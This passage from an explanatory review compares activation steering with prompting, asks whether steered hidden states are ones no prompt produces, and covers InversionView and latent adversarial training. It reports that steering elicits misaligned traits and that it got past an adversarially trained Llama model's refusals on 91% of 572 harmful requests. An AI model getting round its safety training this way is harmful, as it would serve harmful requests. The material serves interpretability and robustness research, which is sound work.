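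Prompts can cause changes of a similar form. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes the effect of adding an instruction to a prompt as a set of vectors added to the hidden states of the response. These vectors depend on the prompt and on the response so far, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere.

Steering and prompting can also produce similar behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scored how strongly responses showed a given trait under each method. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting a Llama model scored 87.9. For misaligned behaviour, the scores were 71.3 and 69.4. Steering did much worse at imitating public figures, scoring 51.4 compared with 89.1 for prompting. So prompts may easily produce the same behaviour as steering, even if no prompt produces the steered model's internal state.

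### Whether an unreachable state computes anything new

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common edits move hidden states away from those a model naturally produces. Some departures are harmless, for example when the difference does not affect later layers. Others activate "hidden pathways" that play no part in the model's normal behaviour. The study found no general way to tell which departures are harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this is difficult partly because nobody knows in advance which edits to a real network succeed for the right reason.

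One way around this is to train a model on a task whose rules are known. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves between eight states and write down the state after each move. Each state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had written this bit, they changed the hidden state to represent the opposite bit but left the written token unchanged.

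If the model uses the edited bit, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases for one version of the rules and 91% for another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's answer tended to change to match. So the edit had changed the state the model was computing from, rather than just pushing it towards a particular answer.

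The edited hidden state is almost certainly unreachable, meaning that no prompt produces it exactly, because it combines one prompt's state with an adjustment computed from averages. The model still applied its usual rule to it, so an unreachable state can take part in an ordinary computation.

Steering the same model gave the intended next state in 64% of new cases under the first set of rules. Its answers were similar to those from the direct edit, but the changes that produced them were quite different. The added vector was about twice as large as the direct edit, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the direct edit used.

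Shih and colleagues also tested steering on ordinary language tasks. They gave a model ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so that they no longer demonstrated the task. They then tried to restore the correct answer by changing the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. The table shows how much each change increased the model's preference for the correct answer over an alternative. On this scale, 100% is the increase from replacing the hidden state at that position, at every remaining layer, with the state from a prompt whose examples are correct.

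| Change to the last state | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt, at all remaining layers | 100% | 100% |
| State from the correct prompt, at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, full size | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector for a different task, same size as the full vector | 67% | −3% |

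The full steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' states in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they did almost nothing. Replacing the last state with the one a correct prompt produces at the same layer also did almost nothing, so in these two cases steering didn't work by recreating that state. In Qwen, the vector for a different task worked at least as well as the intended one, which suggests that part of the effect came from making a large change in any of several directions.

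This is good evidence that a steered state can work differently from its natural counterpart, but it comes from one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. A correct prompt may also spread the necessary information over several positions and layers, so changing a single state would miss most of it.

A prompt with correct examples gives the right answer, so the study also doesn't show that steering achieved something no prompt could. To show that, researchers would have to specify an effect and prove that no prompt produces it, as a solver can prove that no input gives y = 5 in the example network. None of these studies contains such a proof for a language model.

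### Sampling inputs that come close

Instead of asking for an exact match, we can look for inputs that produce nearly the same state. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, define the ε-preimage of a state z as all inputs x for which

D(f(x), z) ≤ ε,

where f(x) is the state that x produces, D is a measure of distance and ε is a threshold. The set is usually too large to list, so they train a second language model, the decoder, to generate inputs from a given state. They then run each generated input through the original model and measure how close its state is to z. Every input that passes is therefore a correct member of the set, but the decoder may miss others.

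In one test, a small transformer counted how often a chosen letter appeared in a string. Partway through the network, all the sampled inputs within the threshold had the same chosen letter and the same count. Later in the network, they still had the same count but the chosen letter varied, so the network had largely discarded the letter once it was no longer needed.

This is consistent with the theorem that a hidden state identifies the whole prompt. The theorem treats two states as distinct if they differ at all, while InversionView ignores differences below the threshold ε. Huang and colleagues chose ε so that the inputs within it had something recognisable in common, and a different value could change the interpretation.

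InversionView might also find a prompt whose state is close to a steered one. We could then run the model on that prompt and see whether it behaves the same way. Finding nothing would be weak evidence that no such prompt exists, because the decoder is trained only on states that real inputs produced and might generate poor candidates for other states. Huang and colleagues tested InversionView on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

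### Training on perturbed hidden states

Latent adversarial training searches for changes to a model's hidden states that cause bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. Many of these changes are ones that no prompt could cause. If a model behaved well across a range of states that included every state a prompt can produce, it would behave well for every prompt. Proponents see training on the extra states as a margin of safety against prompts that nobody has thought of. However, learning to handle states that never occur may make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

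The margin has limits. Mishra and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had undergone this training. It complied with none of 572 harmful requests without steering and 91% of them with steering, counting a response as compliant if it contained no common refusal phrases.
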